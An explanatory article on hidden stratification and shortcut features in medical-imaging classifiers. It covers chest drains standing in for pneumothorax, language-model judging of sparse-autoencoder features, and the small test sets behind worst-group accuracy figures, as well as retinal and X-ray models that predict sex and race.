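*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed the classifier's mistakes, noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, and then labelled which test cases had drains.

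The classifier's AUC, the probability that it scores a random X-ray with a pneumothorax above a random one without it, was 0.87 overall. It was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. About 80% of the cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found and treated the pneumothorax. An untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening, while a treated one is usually benign, so the classifier did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The researchers use the term hidden stratification for cases like this, where a good average conceals poor results on an unlabelled subgroup within a class.

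They also tried to find such subgroups automatically by clustering the network's activations. Drains appeared in 84% of the pneumothorax images in the cluster with few errors and 17% of those in the cluster with many. The method did not usefully separate the subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays. In either case, a person has to look at the clusters and recognise what differs.

*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in CheXpert, another public collection, with an AUC of 0.85 for patients with drains and 0.77 for those without. Two data science students with no experience of medical imaging labelled the drains, which suggests that the proxy is much easier to learn to recognise than the disease. Drains can also make a classifier's results differ between groups of patients. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), results differed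 significantly between men and women, but the difference was no longer significant after the researchers balanced the test patients by drain.

### What radiologists count as evidence

Radiologists have written down much of what a pneumothorax looks like. The review *Spontaneous Pneumothorax* describes the key sign as a visible line at the edge of the lung, separated from the chest wall by a dark space without lung markings. This description has exceptions, like the conditions that engineers wrote for pedestrians. *Reading chest radiographs in the critically ill (Part I)* warns that a fold of skin can mimic the line, and that lung markings beyond the line do not rule out the disease.

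When patients lie down, the air moves elsewhere and the line may not appear in its usual place. *Occult pneumothorax, revisited* lists indirect clues for these cases, including an unusually deep, dark angle beside the diaphragm (the deep sulcus sign), a lowered diaphragm and an unusually sharp heart outline. Doctors often miss air that collects beneath the lung, and *Thoracic abnormal air collections in patients in the intensive care unit* suggests that they don't know the X-ray anatomy of that space well enough.

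A developer could therefore write a fairly good partial specification, but its terms have the same grounding problem as "leg" and "torso". Someone or something has to decide whether a pale line in a particular image is the edge of a lung, a skin fold or a tube.

### Sparse autoencoders

Before a language model can judge a network's features, researchers have to separate them. A network's activations for one patch of an image are a list of numbers, and each number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder, the tool behind the earlier spaniel rule, separates these using a large learned dictionary of patterns. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) gives the equations for the type that Fel and colleagues used. With z for the activations, they are

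c = TopK(W_enc (z − b_dec) + b_enc) and ẑ = W_dec c + b_dec.

The first equation gives every pattern a strength, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. The second adds up the chosen patterns to rebuild the activations. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise ‖z − ẑ‖², the squared reconstruction error.

Suppose the activations have two numbers, the dictionary has the four patterns (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the constants are zero and k = 1. For z = (1.3, 1.6), multiplying z by each pattern gives strengths of 1.3, 1.6, 2.06 and 0.08. The autoencoder keeps only the third pattern, which has the largest strength, and rebuilds z as 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65). A dictionary can have more patterns than the activations have numbers because few patterns are active at once.

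Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a pattern may not correspond to anything a doctor would name. For example, one pattern could respond to both a drain and the edge of a collapsed lung, because both are pale lines.

SHIFT, an earlier method for text, relied on people to judge such patterns. It corrected a classifier that had learned to predict people's professions from training data in which gender matched profession perfectly. According to *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, SHIFT raised the classifier's accuracy on unbiased data from 63% to 93%. In that follow-up's own runs, removing 55 patterns gave an accuracy of 88.5%, and removing only the ten that respond to individual words gave 85.6%. Anyone can judge whether "she" is relevant to being a surgeon, but judging a highlighted patch of an X-ray takes medical knowledge.

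### Asking a language model about 120 features

Fel and colleagues built a perfectly confounded training set of 1,152 CheXpert X-rays, each from a different patient. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and half showed neither. They used RAD-DINO, a network pretrained on chest X-rays that represents each image patch as 768 numbers. They froze the network and trained a linear readout on top.

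Their sparse autoencoder split these activations into 12,288 features, with 64 active at a time. They kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Because drain and disease always coincide in these images, those 120 could include features of either one.

For each feature, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training X-rays that activated that feature most, with the relevant patches highlighted. It returned a score from 0 to 10 and a short description, without access to the drain labels. The researchers ran it with two prompts.

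| | Tube prompt | General prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the feature mark a tube, drain, catheter or line? | Does it mark something that is not itself evidence of pneumothorax? |
| Says that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain | Yes | No |
| Features kept | 24, classed as a drain or tube and scored 8 or more | 38, scored 8 or more |

With both prompts, the model flagged features that respond to drains. With the general prompt, it also flagged features that respond to ECG leads, text printed on the X-ray, and image borders. A developer who had labelled only the drains would not have looked for these. The printed text included the word "portable", which could be a proxy because hospitals use portable machines for patients too ill to move.

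Only 18 features passed under both prompts. The same language model therefore classed six features as tubes under one prompt but scored them below 8 under the other, so its judgments depend on the prompt's wording.

To turn the verdicts into directions they could penalise, the researchers took 600 X-rays, 150 for each of the four combinations of drain and disease. They scored each X-ray by how strongly it activated the flagged features. Among patients with the disease, they paired the highest-scoring 40% with the lowest-scoring 40%, and did the same among patients without it. The average difference across the 240 pairs gave one concept direction. Because drains vary in side, position and angle, they added further directions in which the pairs differed, using validation data to choose the total number.

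The eight-direction versions contained nearly all of the direction that the researchers had computed from real drain labels. If that direction has length 1, its projection onto the space spanned by the agents' directions had length 0.98, compared with typically about 0.10 for eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space. This is good evidence that the language model found the drain features.

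The pairs are less well controlled than the Waterbirds pairs, which showed the same bird on two backgrounds. Two patients with a pneumothorax, one with a drain and one without, may also differ in how far the lung has collapsed. The penalised directions could therefore include some evidence of the disease.

### What 25 patients per group can show

Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%. Training the same readout on data balanced between the four groups gave 56.0%. Fel and colleagues show the agent-guided results in a bar chart and report that several of the methods, including the gradient penalty, matched or exceeded balanced training.

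The test set had 100 patients, 25 in each group, so each patient is worth four percentage points. If a model's true accuracy in a group is p, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/25) = √(0.56 × 0.44/25) = 0.099,

or about ten points. A measured accuracy of 56% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 37% to 73%. The researchers averaged three training runs, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only 25 patients. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take about 394 patients per group.

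Beating balanced training by one or two patients would therefore not show that a method is better. Even the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is only about six patients. If the two results were independent, that difference would have a standard error of about 14 percentage points, though testing both models on the same patients may make the comparison more precise. Larger, earlier studies provide stronger evidence that classifiers rely on drains.

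Taking the lowest of four uncertain results also biases the figure downwards. A model with a true accuracy of 65% in every group would on average score about 55% in its lowest-scoring group.

Balanced training is also a low standard here, since guessing would give 50%. The labels may be part of the reason. Software extracted CheXpert's labels from radiologists' reports. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that ChestX-ray14, whose labels also came from reports, has positive labels on images taken after treatment. If a drain has already re-expanded the lung, the drain may be the only sign of a pneumothorax left in the image, and a model that correctly ignores the drain will get the label wrong.

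The comparison between the language model and human drain labels is uneven because the penalty based on drain labels used one direction, while the best agent-guided penalties used several. Eight directions also worked better than one when the pairs came from drain labels, so some of the agents' apparent advantage comes from the number of directions.

### When the judge is wrong

The specification came partly from the researchers, who wrote the prompts and chose the cutoff of 8, and partly from the language model, which judged what each highlighted patch showed. Even the general prompt gives medical devices, image borders and printed text as examples of irrelevant cues, and it lists accepted signs of the disease, including the lung-edge line, an area without lung markings and a deep sulcus. The language model therefore had to apply a short radiology summary to pictures, which is easier than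 working out unaided what matters. The paper doesn't report that a radiologist reviewed the 120 verdicts.

The judge may mistakenly approve a proxy, which the classifier can then go on using. It may also flag a real sign of the disease, in which case the penalty discourages the classifier from using that sign. In the two-number bird example, penalising the bird signal would leave the classifier with only the background.

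Under the general prompt, ordinary anatomy should score near the middle of the scale, which reduces the second risk. A judge that mistook an unusually sharp heart outline for normal anatomy would leave the feature alone. Air under the skin is harder to classify, just as people can disagree about whether water is evidence of a duck. *Principles of diagnosis and management of traumatic pneumothorax* includes it among its X-ray examples, but findings that "merely tend to co-occur" with the disease are irrelevant under the general prompt. A judge could reasonably flag it as irrelevant even though a doctor might treat it as a reason to look for a pneumothorax.

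Other language models have performed very unevenly on chest X-rays. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* reports that a model can perform well on average but fail badly on one finding, so a good overall score does not show that a model can recognise the signs of a pneumothorax. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three human readers answered 59% to 81% of questions about chest X-rays correctly, while three models answered 69%, 45% and 5% correctly. Fel and colleagues used a different model as their judge, and diagnosing an image is a different task from describing a highlighted patch.

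Recognising objects that don't belong to the body is probably the easier part. In *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models*, Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) had people write short descriptions of each class, then asked a language model which regions of an image were irrelevant. On knee X-rays with a hospital tag as the proxy, the share of flagged regions that contained part of the tag was 42% for GPT-4o-mini, 87% for GPT-4o and 100% for GPT-5. But the researchers did not intend the model to decide which part of the knee mattered. They also acknowledge that experts may struggle to write the descriptions, having learned some patterns intuitively.

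In *LADDER*, Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) gave a language model sentences from radiology reports that matched what a classifier's correct answers had in common and its mistakes lacked. The language model's suggested proxies included chest tubes, but also loculated pneumothorax, a form of the disease itself in which air is trapped in one part of the chest. They retrain the classifier on balanced examples, so this mistake does little harm, but penalizing the classifier for relying on that feature would suppress real evidence. They leave experts such as clinicians to check the list before any repair.

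A language model that sees only highlighted patches may also miss a proxy spread over the whole image. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes experiments in which a uniform noise shortcut appeared in a network's earlier layers and localised shortcuts appeared in later ones. Fel and colleagues applied their autoencoder only to the network's final output.

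### Why the experiment still needed drain labels

Fel and colleagues gave the language model no drain labels, but they used such labels to balance the 600 X-rays from which they computed the directions. In the confounded training set, every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain, so pairing high-scoring patients with low-scoring ones would not have separated drain from no drain. The method might work without labels on an ordinary hospital collection with a natural mix of patients, but they did not test this.

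They also used drain labels to choose the penalty's strength and the number of directions, by measuring worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients. Without labelled exceptions, this choice would be very difficult. If drain and disease also coincided in the validation set, a model that detected only drains would score 100%, and a developer would see no reason to penalise it. A developer could instead group the validation images by the language model's verdicts, but any mistake in the verdicts would affect both training and validation.

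The drain labels were uncertain too, because they came from an automatic detector. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, trained a detector for CheXpert and measured an AUC of 0.84 on 60 X-rays, so they kept only its most confident predictions. With 25 patients in a group, a few wrong drain labels could noticeably change the worst-group accuracy.

Kina and Petersen use the drain labels to correct the classifier's scores directly. Suppose 75% of training patients with drains have a pneumothorax, compared with 25% of those without drains. If a patient with a drain then scores 75%, or a patient without one scores 25%, the rest of the X-ray has added no evidence, so the correction changes either score to 50%. On test images showing a drain or a pneumothorax but not both, the correction raised an ordinary network's AUC from 0.23 to 0.73, which suggests that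 the network had represented signs of the disease but relied on them too little. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain, so it can correct only for a proxy that someone has already identified.

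## Retinal photographs: when no expert knows the right feature

Radiologists can list the signs of a collapsed lung, even if a computer has trouble applying the list. For some other tasks, a network performs well even though nobody knows which features to look for. The best-studied example is telling a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye.

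Eye specialists take these photographs through the pupil to look for disease. The pictures show the optic disc, a pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the blood vessels that branch from it. They also show the macula, the area used for sharp central vision, with the fovea at its centre. Specialists knew of no visible difference between men's and women's retinas.

Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained networks on photographs of 284,335 patients from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and EyePACS, an American screening service for diabetic eye disease. On new patients from each source, the AUC for predicting sex was 0.97, so given a random man and a random woman, the networks would score the man as more likely to be male 97% of the time.

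Nobody specified an intended feature for this task, beyond assuming that the network should base its answer on the eye itself and not on the camera, the clinic or the patient's make-up. Make-up is a plausible cue. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) collected ophthalmologists' guesses about what the network used, which ranged from the distance between disc and fovea to traces of mascara.

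Heat maps narrowed the search only slightly. Poplin and colleagues showed 100 images with maps to ophthalmologists who didn't know which prediction each map was for. The maps for sex mostly highlighted the optic disc. But the researchers made them with smaller, less accurate networks, which may have used different features from the network that scored 0.97.

Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, tested a similar classifier on patients from a different source. It was 86.5% accurate on UK Biobank photographs and 78.6% accurate on 252 photographs from Moorfields, a London eye hospital. Most of the drop came from diseased eyes. Accuracy was 85.4% when the fovea was healthy and 69.4% when it was not. The researchers therefore suggest that the network uses the fovea, though disease could also have changed other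 parts of these eyes. The classifier was still 77.0% accurate on UK Biobank photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to assess, so it seems unlikely that it relied on fine anatomical detail in those photographs.

### Measuring the retina by hand

One approach starts with properties that eye doctors can already measure. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in color fundus photographs that can be used by humans*, measured the colour around the optic disc, the shape of the disc, and the angles and paths of the main vessels in 112 healthy volunteers. A regression that combined these properties predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. Women tended to have more oval discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and more green and blue around the disc.

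The group later took 42 measurements from each of 1,653 people aged 40 or over on the Japanese island of Kumejima, and the AUC rose to 0.80, well above chance but far below 0.97. In *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026), Yamashita and colleagues still describe the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

Dieck and colleagues instead started by training a network, which was 82.9% accurate on UK Biobank photographs. They then covered small parts of 120 photographs with grey squares to see where this changed the network's output. The area around the optic disc mattered in 80% of them and the centre of the macula in about half. Next, they marked the disc and fovea by hand in 15,000 photographs, but the sizes and positions of the two overlapped too much between the sexes to be useful. After studying hundreds of photographs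 that the network had classified confidently, they settled on the angles between vessels, as Yamashita and colleagues had. They found no colour difference, probably because their adjustments to the photographs had evened out colour.

They also tested a biological explanation. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off, which might leave a patchwork pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they can't have the patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified them as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, which is good evidence against this explanation. The network could still have been relying on mascara, which women with Turner syndrome can wear too.

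Dieck and colleagues tested whether people could use the vessel angles by putting a tutorial and quiz online. The 210 participants averaged 54% on single photographs, barely better than guessing, and ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else.

### Taking hypotheses from a network and testing them on new eyes

Testing dozens of properties on one group of people is likely to produce some false positives. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues raised this objection to the first Yamashita study in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023). They proposed a four-phase procedure that uses separate sets of photographs to develop the network, test hypotheses and confirm the results.

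1. They trained a network on healthy eyes. With only 3,306 training images, its AUC was 0.66 on test images from one source and 0.73 on those from another.
2. They examined heat maps and used a program to alter photographs so that the network's output became more strongly "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc. From this they wrote down 14 hypotheses, such as "the area around the disc is darker in men".
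3. They measured all 14 properties in 100 new photographs. Nine differed significantly in the predicted direction.
4. They measured those nine again in 400 more photographs, correcting for the number of tests. Five held up.

The table shows some of the effect sizes, meaning the difference between the male and female averages divided by the standard deviation.

| Property | Effect in 100 photographs | Effect in 400 photographs | Confirmed? |
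|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches in men | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| More vessel junctions in men | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Greater total vessel length in men | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| More vessel coverage in one quarter of the retina in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Darker area around the disc in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Larger optic disc in men | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Larger vessel-free zone at the fovea in women | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

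Every effect shrank, which is normal when researchers keep only the significant results from a small sample. Without the fourth phase, they would have reported that men have larger optic discs. Even the confirmed list is a little uncertain, because the statistical test treated every photograph as independent, but the 500 photographs in the last two phases came from 367 patients.

These signs are also weak. An effect of 0.30 means that, in a random pair of a man and a woman, the man has more vessel junctions about 58% of the time. If all five signs were independent, combining them would identify the man in about 65% of pairs. The true figure is probably lower, since an eye with more branches also has more junctions.

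The researchers then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. Each trial showed a man's retina beside a woman's, and the participant had to pick the man's. Training took about 15 minutes and consisted of a short presentation and 50 practice trials with the answers revealed.

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 65.9% |
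| Non-experts | 52.0% | 66.2% |

Training raised the ophthalmologists' scores by 14 percentage points. The reported effect size, d = 2.63, is large because it divides that gain by the spread in their scores, which was only about 5 points. The improvement was consistent, but the doctors still got a third of the pairs wrong. AUC measures the share of such pairs ranked correctly, so the equivalent accuracy for the network trained by Poplin and colleagues is 97%.

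Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with sexing day-old chicks. Professionals take years to acquire that skill, but novices learned it quickly once someone pointed out the distinguishing feature, so the hard part may be finding the feature.

Participants did about as well as the five signs would allow even if the signs were independent, so they may have learned something else during practice. The test pairs may also have differed more than average. The study had no group that practised without the presentation, which would have helped to separate the effect of the named signs from that of practice.

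The study also doesn't show that the network relied on the five signs. The last two phases measured differences between men and women, but the researchers didn't edit the vessels in a photograph to see whether the network's answer changed. The later tests didn't cover signs that the researchers missed in the second phase, such as any at the macula.

### The diabetic retinopathy follow-up

Two years later the group applied the first half of this procedure to diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the vessels of the retina. Delavari and colleagues, in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), chose 2,967 photographs so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, blood sugar and severity of disease. Two networks predicted sex with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75. The networks' heat maps highlighted the macula in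 women, and the optic disc and outlying vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women with the disease may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to abnormal growth of new vessels.

They present this as a hypothesis, but the contrast may have a simpler explanation that has little to do with diabetes. Ilanchezian (2021) had studied sex differences in retinal photographs with a BagNet, which uses only small squares of an image. According to the 2023 paper by Delavari and colleagues, most of that network's evidence for men came from the disc, and most of its evidence for women came from the macula. The follow-up had no healthy eyes from the same source for comparison and no measurements of swelling or new vessels. VCHRI's *Specialized AI could elevate diabetes-related blindness risk prevention* (2026) reports that the team is running another study to test the hypothesis.

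### Recorded race in X-rays

A network can also predict patients' self-reported race from their X-rays, which radiologists generally believed to be impossible. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) measured AUCs of 0.94 to 0.99 for identifying Black patients from chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when they tested networks on images from a different hospital system. They then tried to explain the result.

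| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body build | Predict race from body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Breast tissue, in mammograms | Predict race from breast density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Different diseases | Predict race from diagnoses alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Different diseases | Test the network only on X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Different diseases | Train the network on data with equal rates of disease | 0.75 |
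| Bone density | Remove detail from the brightest parts of the X-ray | 0.94–0.96 |
| Overall brightness | Predict race from average brightness | 0.50 |
| Several of these together | Predict race from age, sex, diagnoses and body build | 0.64–0.65 |

It counts against an explanation if the model scores low using that factor alone or scores high with the factor removed. Most of the explanations fail by this standard. Disease is the exception, because the score dropped well below the usual figure, to 0.75, after the researchers equalised it. Disease may have contributed, or balancing the data may have left too few images to train on.

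The signal wasn't in any particular part of the X-ray either. In most cases, networks performed nearly as well with a ninth of the image as with all of it. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital could still predict race. Performance stayed high even after a filter removed so much that the radiologists on the team couldn't tell the image was an X-ray.

The list rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. Body-mass index is one number computed from height and weight, while an X-ray shows where a person carries fat and muscle, so the X-ray could allow a good prediction even if the index doesn't. The tests also cover only explanations that somebody thought of and had data for. There may be no single sign to find. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social and political category, so the network could be combining many small differences in ancestry, health and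 living conditions.

### Tracing race predictions to confounders

Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) trained networks on videos from Stanford and tested them at another hospital, Cedars-Sinai. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.85, but race with an AUC of only 0.63 to 0.71. Networks trained on the same view of the heart at Cedars-Sinai did even worse on race, with AUCs of 0.54 to 0.60.

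The researchers suspected that the networks were detecting confounders, other characteristics that differ between the groups. To test this, they changed the mix of men and women in the data. Suppose 80% of the white patients are men and 80% of the others are women. A program that detects sex perfectly and knows nothing about race will then rank a random white patient above a random non-white one with an AUC of

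0.8 × 0.8 + ½ × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.80,

where the second term counts ties as half. With equal shares of men in both groups, the same program would score 0.50.

The networks behaved much like this program. Their AUC for race ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, depending on the mix of sexes or ages. When the researchers varied the racial mix instead, the AUC for sex stayed between 0.81 and 0.83. This suggests that the networks detect something about sex directly, which fits the known differences between men's and women's hearts.

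The experiment shows that a network can use sex to predict race, but sex explains little of the original result. At Cedars-Sinai, 58.5% of white patients and 54.1% of Black patients were men, so even a perfect sex detector would separate the two groups with an AUC of only 0.52. Other confounders would have to explain the rest. Medical records of conditions such as high blood pressure and kidney disease predicted white versus non-white with an AUC of 0.62, about as well as the videos did. Duffy and colleagues don't extend their conclusion to X-rays, where the predictions were much stronger and held up better at other hospitals.

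### Telling a new sign from a proxy

Tests on outside data can expose a proxy that belongs to one clinic, such as a camera setting, but not one that occurs everywhere. Women wear mascara in both London and Vancouver, for example, and hospitals everywhere treat collapsed lungs with chest drains. A real sign can also fail on outside data if disease hides it, which may have happened at Moorfields. Agreement between different methods is more persuasive. In Japan, researchers measuring photographs by hand found more green and blue around the disc in women, and in Vancouver, researchers working from a network's heat maps found that the same area was brighter in women.

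Using a different kind of scan can rule out some problems with the camera as the explanation. According to *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a network by Munk and colleagues predicted sex with an AUC of 0.80 from retinal photographs and 0.90 from three-dimensional scans of the retina's layers. The scans don't record colour, so a network can predict sex without it. The networks for photographs may use different features.

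Matching the groups on a trait removes its influence, but researchers can only match on traits that someone recorded. Matching can also remove differences they want to find. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* reports that on Kumejima, people of either sex with a more "masculine" retina tended to have longer eyes. If men's retinas look different partly because men's eyes are longer, matching men and women by eye length would remove some of the real difference. Whether eye length is a confounder or part of that difference depends on what the researchers want to know.

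Changing an image shows which features a network relies on. Dieck and colleagues did this crudely, using grey squares to test whole regions. The review *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* calls for more tests of this kind, because heat maps show only an association. Researchers can find out where a feature comes from by changing how they take the photograph. Photographing the same women with and without mascara, or the same people with two cameras, would settle some of the guesses about this. None of the retinal studies described here made such comparisons.

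A biological mechanism would give a reason to expect the sign in new patients, and sex hormones are one candidate. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* followed schoolchildren from an average age of 8.5 to 11.5. The score for distinguishing boys from girls using measurements made by hand on their retinal photographs rose from 56% to 73%, where 50% is chance. Puberty begins at about that age, which makes mascara a less likely explanation for the measured differences.

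But researchers can easily fit a mechanism to the data afterwards. Hormones are thought to protect women from high blood pressure and diabetes, so Yamashita and colleagues expected women with these conditions to have less "feminine" retinas, but on Kumejima their retinas were more feminine. The researchers then divided the women at age 50, found the difference only in the older group, and suggested that high hormone levels had delayed these women's illness until menopause. When they analysed sex, age, smoking and both conditions together, only sex was related to how feminine a retina looked.

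### When human recognition is the wrong standard

Requiring a model to use features that people recognise makes sense for everyday objects, because people's judgement defines what counts as a car or a cat. But neither a patient's sex nor whether they will have a heart attack depends on what an ophthalmologist can see. A model restricted to signs that doctors already know could never reveal a new one, and *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* argues that experts' existing beliefs can get in the way of finding new signs.

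However, a new sign can be real and still add little to what a doctor already knows. Poplin and colleagues also predicted which patients would have a heart attack, stroke or similar event within five years, with an AUC of 0.70 from the photograph alone. The patient's age alone gave 0.66, and the network could estimate age very accurately. Much of its prediction may therefore have come from age, which a doctor could learn by asking. A better test of such a model is whether it improves predictions for patients of the same age, sex and blood pressure.

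Race raises a different problem, because sometimes a diagnostic model shouldn't use a feature even if it is real, predictive and stable across hospitals. Gichoya and colleagues cite earlier findings that chest X-ray models more often wrongly labelled Black patients and women as healthy. They doubt that developers can fix this by removing racial information from the images, because none of the filters, masks or reductions in resolution they tried removed it without severely degrading the picture. They recommend checking a model's performance separately by race, sex and age, and designing models to produce equal outcomes. Developers can set that requirement without knowing which feature reveals race, but they need records of patients' race to check it.
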